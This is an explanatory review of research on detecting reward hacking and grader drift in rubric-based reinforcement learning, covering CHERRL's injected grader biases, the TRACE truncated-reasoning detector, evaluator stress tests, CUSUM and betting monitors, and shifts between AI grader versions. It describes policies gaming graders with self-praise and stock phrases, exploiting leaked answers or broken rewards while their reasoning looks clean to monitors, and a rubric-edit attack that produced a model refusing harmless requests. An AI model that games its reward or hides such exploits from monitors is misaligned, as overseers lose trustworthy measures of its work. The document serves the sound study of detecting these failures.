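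Δ = average of [ ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric) ],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The average covers ten answers to each of 300 prompts.

Suppose a 100-token answer has a total log-probability of −60 with the rubric and −90 without it. Per token, that is −0.6 and −0.9, so Δ is −0.3, and each token is typically about 1.35 times as likely when the policy can see the rubric. If training raises the total without the rubric to −70, Δ becomes −0.1. Δ moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

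In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 over the course of training. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that climb early and then level off are highly correlated. With the weak graders, Δ peaked mid-training and then stalled or reversed, while the training reward peaked at or near the final check. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference score. On the medical prompts with the weak grader, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, Δ peaked at step 325 and the reference score at step 400.

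The gap could also close only because the answers written with the rubric got worse and became more like the policy's ordinary answers. To check this, the researchers had the panel grade the answers written with the rubric at ten points in both weak-grader runs. The medical answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, always at least 0.45 above the ordinary ones, so a drop in quality doesn't explain the result. Growth in length doesn't explain it either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

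In those three medical runs, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13% in reference score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The peak was the right place to stop, but missing it would have lowered the score only slightly. It marks the end of real improvement rather than the start of false credit, which was already common at the first check in the weak-grader runs.

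The more serious limitation is that Δ uses the rubric as the standard, so a policy that thoroughly learns a bad rubric will have an excellent Δ. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, but judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the original policy's answers.

### Training with a known bias

To test a detector, somebody has to know when the hacking began, and in an ordinary run nobody does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this by building a known flaw into the grader. In its environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL),

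proxy reward = clean score + α · b.

The clean score is an ordinary AI grader's rubric score, between 0 and 1. Another grader checks the answer for one chosen feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. If the chosen feature is self-praise at the end, an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that ends with self-praise gets 1.1, which is higher than a plain answer with a clean score of 0.9.

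The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts, one medical and one about following detailed instructions. They tried four features on each: particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. The model never learned to use friendly closings in the instruction task or the fixed layout in the medical task, probably because it so rarely wrote them by chance, and GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

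The researchers date the onset of reward hacking using the average bonus, which is the average proxy reward minus the average clean score, and the share of answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. They smooth both measures over five steps and find the first step at which both exceed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations of thresholds, take the most frequent result as the onset and report the full range. An average bonus of 0.10 means that 20% of answers already earn the bonus, so "onset" here means that the behavior has become common.

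| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset, in steps (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

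The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps, where success means a clean score above 0.5. If 10% of successful answers and 5% of unsuccessful ones contain a phrase, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.05/0.95), or 2.1. Features that were more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones became common sooner. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces such a feature along with the rest of a successful answer, before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so training at first selected against it.

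This explanation makes sense, but six runs are weak evidence for it, and the two lowest ratios both belong to self-praise. The CHERRL paper also states that the pattern holds when α changes, but its figures don't really support that. It repeats the runs for the medical word bias and the layout bias with α at 0.3 and 1.0. Both times, the layout bias had the higher odds ratio but took hold much later (316 steps against 133, and 262 against 70). Those runs involve different tasks, so they don't refute the explanation, but they show that the odds ratio doesn't reliably predict onset.

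Once a habit starts to appear, it can spread quickly. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, the share of high-scoring answers containing them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who checks every 25 steps could miss the whole transition. The share with the fixed layout took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed this up. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time, so the layout probably spread slowly because it was harder to write.

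CHERRL also shows how held-out evaluations can mislead. After training with the self-praise bonus on the instruction task, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the same policy scored 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 it had before training and well above the 8.5 of a policy trained without any bonus. The team suspects that the comparing model favors the same habits as the biased grader. In the medical run with the word bias, the HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 44.4, while training without the bonus reached 47.4. A developer who saw only the rise would have taken it for progress.

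### Finding the onset from the log alone

Because the researchers knew when reward hacking began, they could test detectors. Each detector received the prompts, the policy's answers and the training step, but not the clean score or the bonus.

The team's detector is a language-model agent that can open any part of the log, count phrases, run programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful runs, it typically surveyed early, middle and late answers, picked a feature that had changed, and measured how common it was at several points. It then narrowed the search to the steps where the feature spread. The team compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could also search the log freely but lacked the detector's special tools. A simpler monitor read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately.

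| Detector | Onsets found | Total steps outside the reference ranges | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 6 of 6 | 86 to 329 | $0.46 to $1.56 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 172, over three runs | $0.003 |
| Step-by-step monitor that also saw the scores | 3 of 6 | 255, over three runs | $0.003 |

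The detection agent placed four of the six onsets inside the reference ranges and the other two early, by five or six steps. The step-by-step monitors, which used the same language model, missed all three medical runs, and giving a monitor the scores didn't help. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself and becomes suspicious only when nearly every late answer ends that way and few early ones do.

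The comparison isn't entirely fair to the monitors, because the agent processed about 17 times as much text, and 16 evenly spaced checks in a 631-step run are about 42 steps apart. But reading more is not enough if the detector checks the wrong steps. In one trial with a different language model, an agent compared only the first and last steps. It correctly recognised the hacking but dated its onset to step 631 instead of step 116. A person who spots a suspicious habit in late answers can avoid this mistake by checking halfway back through the log, then halfway again, until the habit disappears.

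There are three reasons to be cautious about the six-out-of-six result. Most importantly, all six test runs contained reward hacking, so even a detector that always reports hacking would have missed nothing. The experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run, and the two runs in which the bias never caught on would have been a good first test of this. The agent also worked on complete logs after training, when the hacking was already widespread in the late answers. During training, it would have to notice a change without knowing whether the change would last. Finally, the agent was less accurate at identifying the type of hacking than at dating its start. It labelled the medical word bias "length inflation", although it cited the right phrase as evidence.

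### One injected bias and many real ones

A grader in ordinary use has many biases at once, and CHERRL leaves combinations of biases to future work. There is some reason to expect the method to carry over. The agent didn't know which feature earned the bonus, and it used the same procedure to find words, tones and layouts. The graders in these runs also had whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B already has, so the log was not completely free of other biases.

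But the injected biases were large and easy to see. Suppose a grader gives a bonus of 0.05 for each of ten features instead of 0.5 for one, and each feature appears in 20% of answers. The average bonus is still 0.10, but ordinary variation in quality will easily hide the effect of any one feature. Some of the features may also be partly good. Longer medical answers do cover more, so a gradual increase in length can reflect real improvement at first and padding later, with no clear break between them.

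Many grader errors also leave no characteristic phrase in the answers. Counting words wouldn't reveal that a grader keeps accepting answers that meet only one part of a compound criterion, since the missing part is different in every answer. CHERRL is therefore good evidence for comparing answers over time instead of one by one, but it only weakly supports the claim that an agent would find the start of reward hacking in an ordinary run. A more realistic test would add several small biases at once and include some runs with no bias.

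### Measuring reasoning effort

Some reward hacking is hard to detect even by comparing answers, because the policy writes plausible reasoning but takes the result from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues look for it by measuring how much the policy's answer depends on the written reasoning. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. It scores answers with the same flawed reward used in training, so it needs no reference grader.

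Suppose the cuts come after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest policy might earn the reward 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the time, because it works out the answer along the way. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn it 70%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the time. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that joins these points. It is about 0.34 for the honest policy and 0.86 for the copying policy. TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the policy's average score before training.

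The researchers planted two kinds of loophole. In the first, they put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number in the mathematics tasks and given openly in the programming tasks. In the second, they broke the reward so that any negative number passed as a correct answer in mathematics and any program containing the word "else" passed in programming. To identify the hacks, they gave the policy a wrong hint or graded the answer with the flaw in the reward removed.

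They compared TRACE with a monitor, a large language model that reads the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real hacks with the share of real hacks that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On a single policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off around 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics problems had the leaked answer, which is closer to a real dataset with one bad source, TRACE's F1 still quickly rose above 0.8.

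The negative-number loophole shows why reading the reasoning can miss reward hacking. The policy learned to solve the problem as usual and then put a minus sign before the result. The reasoning looks fine, but when the policy is forced to answer early, its answers are also negative, and they pass.

The TRACE score rose sharply when the policy began to hack and stayed flat when there was no loophole, so it can also help show when hacking began. Splitting the answers into two groups by score can help find the loophole. When the researchers gave both groups to a language model and asked how they differed, it identified the leaked problem number. The model couldn't do this when the researchers grouped the answers by the monitor's verdicts instead.

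TRACE depends on honest work requiring more reasoning than cheating. If a policy can guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice test, or solve an easy problem immediately, an honest answer also scores high. Policies that learn to write more reasoning than they need will also raise the score. If the starting policy already exploits some loopholes, the threshold is too high. TRACE also has nothing to measure when a policy writes no reasoning. The smallest model in the programming tests stopped writing any when the word "else" was enough to earn the reward.

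Loopholes that take effort to exploit are in principle harder for TRACE to detect but easier for a monitor, so the two methods complement each other. When the leaked answer was a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the policy had to write the calculation out, which allowed the monitor to catch the hack. Wang and colleagues expect that using the TRACE score as a penalty in training would teach the policy to hide the hack until the end of its reasoning, but they didn't test this. All the loopholes were artificial, and TRACE has no results for essays or medical advice, where a forced early answer would be a different and much shorter piece of writing.

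### Stress-testing the grader

Anyone who suspects that the grader overrates a feature can test this by changing the feature and grading the answer again. Suppose an answer with headings and a self-congratulatory last line gets 8 out of 10, and the same content in plain paragraphs gets 5. Presentation then accounts for three points. If removing an essential warning lowers the score by only half a point, the grader is giving too much weight to presentation and too little to content.

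Akter, Shihab and Sharma, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, build a detector on this idea. The Evaluator Stress Test makes controlled changes to separate gains due to content from gains due to formatting or, in simulated worlds, to errors in the physics. It also audits whether the changes preserve meaning, because a careless rewrite can make an answer worse, in which case the answer deserves its lower score.

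The paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots. That means 78.4% of the flagged episodes were real reward hacking, and the detector found 81.7% of all the hacking. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures on the same number of labelled episodes, but for a set of six detectors that analyse the episodes statistically. It is therefore unclear how much the figures show about stress tests.

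Two of those six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, which a developer without a reference grader can't do. The other four check for unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high scores, odd patterns in the reward, and tampering with the program that computes it. All of these except the tampering detector would also flag an agent that had found an unexpectedly good strategy.

Precision also depends on how common reward hacking is. If it made up 30% of the labelled episodes, the reported figures would imply that the detector wrongly flags about 10% of honest episodes. In a new run where only 2% of episodes involve hacking, 1,000 episodes would then produce about 16 correct alarms and 94 false ones, and precision would fall to around 15%. Any detector that runs early in training has this problem, because hacking is still rare then.

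Other tools stress-test AI graders. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) changes the structure of a model's reasoning while keeping the final answer, to test graders that score each step. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates edits that preserve the meaning, which should not affect the score, and edits that change the meaning, which should. A grader needs to pass both tests, because one that gives every answer the same score would pass the first.

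These tests are most useful for following up a suspicion from the log. If late answers keep ending with "feel free to ask", a developer can delete the phrase from a few hundred of them and have the training grader score them again. Under CHERRL's word bias, the score would drop by half a point even though the content is unchanged. Repeating the test on answers from earlier steps would show when the phrase became common enough to matter. The test works only for features that somebody thinks of removing. It doesn't work when the grader credits an answer for advice it never gave, because there is no phrase to delete.

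## Telling apart changes in the agent, the grader and the standard

Suppose a grader agreed with people on 90% of a coding agent's answers in March and on 85% in September. The agent may have begun to write answers that the grader misjudges. The grader's supplier may have switched to a new model. Or the people who label the answers may have become stricter, for example about missing tests. A developer who mistakes the cause may spoil a good agent by retraining it when only the grader has changed, or may release a bad agent because they blamed the grader.

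### Three sources of drift

Let x be an answer together with its prompt, and p(x) its share of everything the grader receives. Let g(x) be the grader's verdict and h(x) the verdict of people who apply the current standard. Then

agreement = Σ p(x) · [g(x) = h(x)],

where the bracket is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Any drift has to come from p, g or h.

The answers, p, change when the policy learns to write new kinds of answers, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grader. They also change when the tasks do, for example when users start to ask a bug-fixing agent for database migrations. Statisticians call a change in the answers covariate shift if the right verdict on any given answer stays the same. They call a change in the right verdict concept drift, as when a company bans a library and code that uses it becomes unacceptable. New tasks can cause both, because there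 may be no agreed standard yet for a good migration.

The grader, g, changes with a new model version, an edited prompt or a reworded rubric. Neither of the two statistical terms really fits this case, because both come from work on fixed models in a changing world. Grader changes are common in training, however. For example, *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on the policy's latest answers, which changes p and g at the same time.

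### Changing one thing at a time

A developer who has kept the old answers, the old labels and the old grader can test each source separately.

- Grader test: the new grader scores the old answers, and the developer compares its verdicts with the old labels.
- Output test: the old grader scores the new answers. These have no old labels, so people have to label them now.
- Standard test: people label the old answers again, without seeing the old labels, and the developer compares the result with the old grader's verdicts.

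The last three columns show the agreement to expect if only one thing has changed.

| Comparison | Answers | Grader | Labels | Agent changed | Grader changed | Standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | old | old | old | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| September | new | new | new | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Grader test | old | new | old | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Output test | new | old | new | 85% | 90% | 85% |
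| Standard test | old | old | new | 90% | 90% | 85% |

A change in the agent lowers only the output test score, and a change in the grader lowers only the grader test score. A change in the standard lowers the standard test score and also the output test score, because people labelled the new answers by the new standard. A low output test score is therefore evidence that the agent has changed only if the standard test score has stayed at 90%. Even then, the new tasks may have caused the drop, which the developer can check by giving them to an old version of the agent and seeing whether agreement falls there too.

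Real results are seldom this clear. A new grader may be as good as the old one on old answers but worse on new ones. All three tests then give 90%, although the current figure is 85%. The sign of this problem is that the old grader does better than the new one on the new answers.

The output test needs the old grader, and developers who rent a grader may lose access to it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models graded student essays, and one provider withdrew its model halfway through the study. The scores it had already given were still available, but nobody could get new ones. Developers can guard against this by having the old and new graders score the same recent answers before a switch, or by using a grader with downloadable weights.

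When people relabel old answers to test whether their standard has changed, they change some labels even if it hasn't. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose people relabel 500 old answers and change 60 labels. If 30 go from good to bad and 30 from bad to good, the changes are probably noise. If 48 go from good to bad and 12 the other way, people have become stricter. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is about the square root of the number of changed labels, so a difference of 36 is 36/√60, or 4.6 standard errors.

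### How many anchors a test needs

An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers with trusted labels that the grader rescores at intervals. A larger set can reveal smaller changes. If the grader normally agrees with 90% of the labels, the standard error of a new measurement with n anchors is √(0.9 · 0.1/n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 anchors and 1.34 for 500. A fall to 85% is therefore about 1.7 standard errors with 100 anchors and about 3.7 with 500. If nothing had changed, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 14 with 100 anchors and less than one time in 3,000 with 500.

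This calculation treats the 90% as exactly known. If the same anchors were scored before and after, it is better to count those on which the grader started or stopped matching the label. Suppose that, of 500 anchors, 35 went from a match to a mismatch and 10 went the other way. The net loss of 25 matches is 25/√45, or again 3.7, standard errors. If 60 matches were lost and 35 gained, the net loss would still be 25 but only 2.6 standard errors, because the grader's verdicts are less stable.

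Changes show up sooner in numerical scores than in pass/fail verdicts. Sunkavalli used 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The graders included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same provider. The newer model's average score was 45 and 125 points higher in two pairs, and 19, 71 and 133 points lower in the others. Comparing the two models' scores on the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of these five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 50 points from essay to essay, near the low end of what Sunkavalli found, 19 points is 1.7 standard errors with 20 essays and 3.8 with 100.

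This comparison needs no human labels, only the old scores. It shows that the grader has changed, but somebody has to label the anchors to determine whether it has become better or worse. Sunkavalli also tried monitoring agreement with human scores instead. With 20 essays, that detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, but didn't show whether the new model was stricter or more lenient.

An average over all anchors can hide a change on one kind of task. If agreement falls by 20 points on a kind of task that makes up 5% of the anchors, the average falls by only one point. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it at the same cost. But splitting 500 anchors among ten kinds of task leaves only 50 for each.

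Distribution tests check whether the answers themselves have changed, and they don't need labels either. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a numerical feature of two samples, such as length. For each length, it takes the share of old answers below that length and the share of new ones, and it reports the largest difference between the two shares. With two samples of 500 answers, a difference of more than about 0.09 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 30% of the old answers and 45% of the new ones are longer than 600 words, the largest difference is at least 0.15, so the test detects a change in length.

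Such a test is not very useful during training, when the answers are supposed to change. It is more useful in deployment with a frozen agent, where a change in the answers usually means that the tasks have changed. In both cases it can show which answers people should label next, but not whether the grader misjudges them.

### False alarms and delay

A developer who repeats a test every week will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Requiring a larger fall to trigger an alarm makes false alarms less likely, but then a lasting five-point fall may never be large enough in any single week to trigger one.

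A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly shortfalls. If xₜ is the agreement in week t and μ is the normal level, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ − xₜ − k),

starting from S₀ = 0. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the usual choice is half the smallest shift worth detecting. Suppose the grader scores 100 anchors a week, drawn at random from a larger pool, with μ = 90, k = 2.5 and h = 9.

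| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 91 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no single week is more than two standard errors below normal. The choice of h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These are approximate averages for normally distributed weekly results:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a 5-point fall |
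|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3 weeks |
| 9 | 14 years | 4 weeks |

False alarms will be somewhat more frequent in practice, because agreement near 90% has more room to fall than to rise. With h at 9, a fall of two points, which is less than the allowance, takes about 29 weeks to detect. During a training run of a few days, the developer would have to check every few dozen steps instead of every week, and a delay of four checks may be too long.

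Li compared several detectors on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant answers with human ratings. After every fifth answer, the grader rescored one of 200 anchors. A simple test on the most recent anchors, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. A method similar to the CUSUM chart, tuned on other streams, reduced the false-alarm rate to 8%. However, it detected a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, only 8% of the time.

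Li's own detector works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each anchor score, bets that the gap between the grader's score and the human label has moved away from its original average. Each score multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ · (original average gap − current gap),

where λ is the size of the bet. A second series bets in the other direction. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. If every gap came out 0.05 below the original average, a λ of 2 would increase the wealth by 10% per score, and it would pass 100 after 49 scores. Real gaps vary, which slows this down. In the comparison, the detector gave false alarms in 3% of streams and detected the switch to the more lenient model in 97%. It took a median of about 500 answers to do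 so.

The anchors also help to show whether the agent or the grader has changed, because a change in the agent can't affect the grader's scores on old answers. Li runs one monitor on new answers and another on the anchors. Li attributes the change to the grader if the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the other monitor does, and to the agent otherwise.

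This depends on the anchors revealing a change in the grader soon enough. Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores of new answers as well. The method wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 29 of 120 streams with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. In another test, Li artificially lowered the grader's scores by about a quarter of the scale and used the 50-answer waiting period. When only the grader had changed, the method never attributed the change to the agent with 200 anchors, but did so in 48 of 60 streams with 50 anchors scored a quarter as often.

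The changes in the streams were simulated by scoring the same answers with a different model or prompt, or by altering the scores. When the agent and the grader both change, the method reports only the grader's change, so someone still has to check the agent afterwards. The method also assumes the human labels stay valid. Li acknowledges that the anchors need fresh labels if the standard changes.

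### New versions of a grader

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured how much the verdicts of current models change between versions. The models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before anyone knew the decisions. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus would accept fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6 (February 2026) and version 5.5 (September 2026). Two Gemini models differed by 53 points on 60 papers. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 rated 82% of papers as acceptable and Opus 5.5 rated 12%. Human reviewers gave an accepting score in 31% of their reviews, so by their standard Opus 4.6 was too lenient and Opus 5.5 too strict.

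The ranking of the papers changed much less. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A developer who uses such scores to compare answers might hardly notice the switch, but a fixed pass mark would stop working. Even when Guo's prompt told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

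Part of the change is in the criticism itself, rather than in how the model converts it into a score. Guo removed all scores from the written reviews and had both versions rate each other's text. The later version's text lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, averaged over the two versions as raters. After a neutral rewrite, the later reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the earlier ones. Another model judged that the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets, so the later version doesn't seem to have invented its extra objections.

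Newer graders are not always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), three pairs of open-weight models scored machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the shift in scores, measured in standard deviations, for 48 anchors and for a wider set of proposals. It also gives the share of the top 30% that changed.

| Change of grader | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider set | Top 30% replaced |
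|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score as f(w · z + b), where z contains its assessments on separate criteria, w their weights, b an offset, and f an increasing function that converts the total into a score. A change in b makes the grader stricter or more lenient but keeps the proposals in the same order, so recalibration can correct it. A change in w can reverse the order. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first wins 6.8 to 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it loses 5.6 to 6.8. No formula applied to the old totals can reproduce this change in order, so the developer has to score everything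 again or keep the old grader.

If f becomes almost flat, the grader gives nearly everything the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 did this, giving 93% of the wider set a single value. It still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model graded code reviews without this problem. An anchor set therefore has to come from the kind of work the grader will score.

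An average can hide a change between versions. Gemma's new version was stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on weak proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on strong ones, so most of the change cancelled out in the average. Zhang and Yang class Qwen's change as mainly one of leniency, but switching to the new version still replaced 12 percentage points more of the top 30% than rerunning the same version did.

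One proposed procedure makes about 200 calls to the new grader before anyone relies on it. The developer first rejects the grader as unfit for use if more than half of its scores have the same value, or if good and flawed work get nearly the same scores. Next, the developer compares the rankings from the old and new versions. If they agree less than two runs of either version do, everything needs to be scored again. If the rankings still agree but more than 10% of the items have crossed the pass mark, recalibration is enough.

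These limits are partly a matter of convention, and Zhang and Yang set them after seeing most of their data. They then applied the limits to two pairs of commercial models and checked one pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on the wider set. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. The anchors gave too large an estimate of the change for Gemma and too small a one here, so they are better for detecting a change in the grader than for measuring its size.

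Recalibration also has limits. Sunkavalli recalibrated each version using 100 essays scored by people, which reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average. But the typical error on a single essay, averaged over all the graders, fell only from 191 to 160 points, because the graders also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

### Edits to the rubric

A new model version usually comes with a new name, but a small edit to a rubric can go unnoticed, or seem harmless because it passes a check on a standard benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that this check is not enough. Some rubric edits roughly preserved a grader's agreement with human preferences on a benchmark but lowered it on other kinds of prompts, by as much as 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. Human judges tended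 to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

The changed preferences also passed into the models trained on them. Ding and colleagues trained language models on labels made with either the original rubric or an edited one. An independent AI judge preferred the model trained with the edited rubric in only 24–43% of comparisons. In one example, a shift toward shorter answers produced a model that replied with a single word where a short explanation would have been better. In another, the trained model refused harmless requests.

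The researchers deliberately searched for harmful edits, so the largest figures show what is possible rather than what a typical edit does. Careless editing may still carry some risk. Rubric variants generated without performance feedback lowered the main grader's agreement on the other prompts by 2–5 points, though results for other graders were mixed. Taking a majority vote of three graders or checking the rubric on a second benchmark helped only partly, and in the worst case neither made much difference. In the experiment, labelling some answers from the area where the grader is in use revealed the loss.

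The way a grader applies a criterion can also change when nobody edits the text. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift, and their survey proposes a measure of it. For a criterion c, a frozen set of reference answers and training step t,

drift(c, t) = 1 − corr( scores at step t, scores at the start ).

They suggest a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers. The drift is 0 if the grader still orders the answers as it did at the start, and 1 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. The same formula gives a drift of 0.27 between the rankings from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on Guo's 57 papers, compared with 0.06 or 0.13 between two runs of the same Opus version on a smaller sample.

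Shan and Shao acknowledge that nobody has validated the measure, and it has two gaps. First, it ignores any change in strictness that keeps the answers in the same order, so the 44-point fall in Guo's acceptance rates doesn't contribute to the 0.27. Second, it is a version of the grader test, so it can't detect all the causes of semantic drift that they list. They attribute the drift to a grader that changes during training, new kinds of answers, and policies that satisfy the letter of a criterion but not its intent. If the grader is frozen and scores consistently, its scores on the reference answers never change, and the measured drift stays at 0 however badly the grader misjudges the policy's new answers.

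### People who revise their criteria

People's standards can change while they are labeling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched people grade language-model outputs and named this criteria drift. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Labels from the beginning and end of one session may therefore follow different standards. Trying to stay consistent can also distort the labels, because some participants gave outputs bad grades to match their earlier grades and not because they thought the outputs were bad.

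*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) found the same behaviour in people using an AI tool to score text. After reading some cases, one participant added the patient's age to a criterion for blood loss, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. This looks like a real improvement. The participant still cared about the same thing, but the cases showed that the written criterion was incomplete.

Other revisions may only reflect the outputs that people happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raised this objection to criteria drift after finding that some themes became less common in people's criteria once they had read concrete outputs. Someone who has just read ten badly formatted answers may add a criterion for formatting and forget about accuracy. The same study notes that language models also tend to fit their criteria to the outputs they are shown. This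 matters when a model rewrites a rubric during training, because the policy then influences the standard it has to meet.

One way to tell these cases apart is to have graders who did not take part in the revision apply both the old and new criteria to a fresh random sample of outputs. If people who see both verdicts still prefer the new ones, the change is probably worth keeping. The developer then has to relabel the anchor set, because a grader that follows the new standard would otherwise be marked wrong wherever the old labels differ from it.

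## What a simulated environment can measure and what it leaves out

Most checks on a grader, including relabelling an anchor set, require people. In simulation, the program running the environment can supply many of the labels instead. It records every object's position or every file's contents, so developers can compare each of the grader's verdicts with what happened. They can also restart the simulation from the same state as often as they like to see what a newer version of the policy does.

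These labels are only as good as the simulation. Its fidelity is how closely the results of an agent's actions match those the same actions would have in real use. The simulated machine or user may behave unrealistically. For example, a drawer may slide more easily than a real one, or a user may explain a request more clearly than customers do. The program's test for success may also differ from what the designers want. It may count the task as a success when the robot opens the drawer but bends its handle, and more accurate physics wouldn't correct that error.

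### How video becomes a reward

A simulator can compute a robot's reward from the positions of objects. Those positions aren't recorded in a real kitchen, so developers have vision-language models judge camera images. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), an early method, gave the model two images and a description of the goal. The model first described how well each image achieved the goal, then converted that description into a preference label in response to a second prompt. *RL-VLM-F* used the labels to train a reward function, much as preference labels are used for text. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used absolute ratings instead of comparisons, to make better use of the model's feedback.

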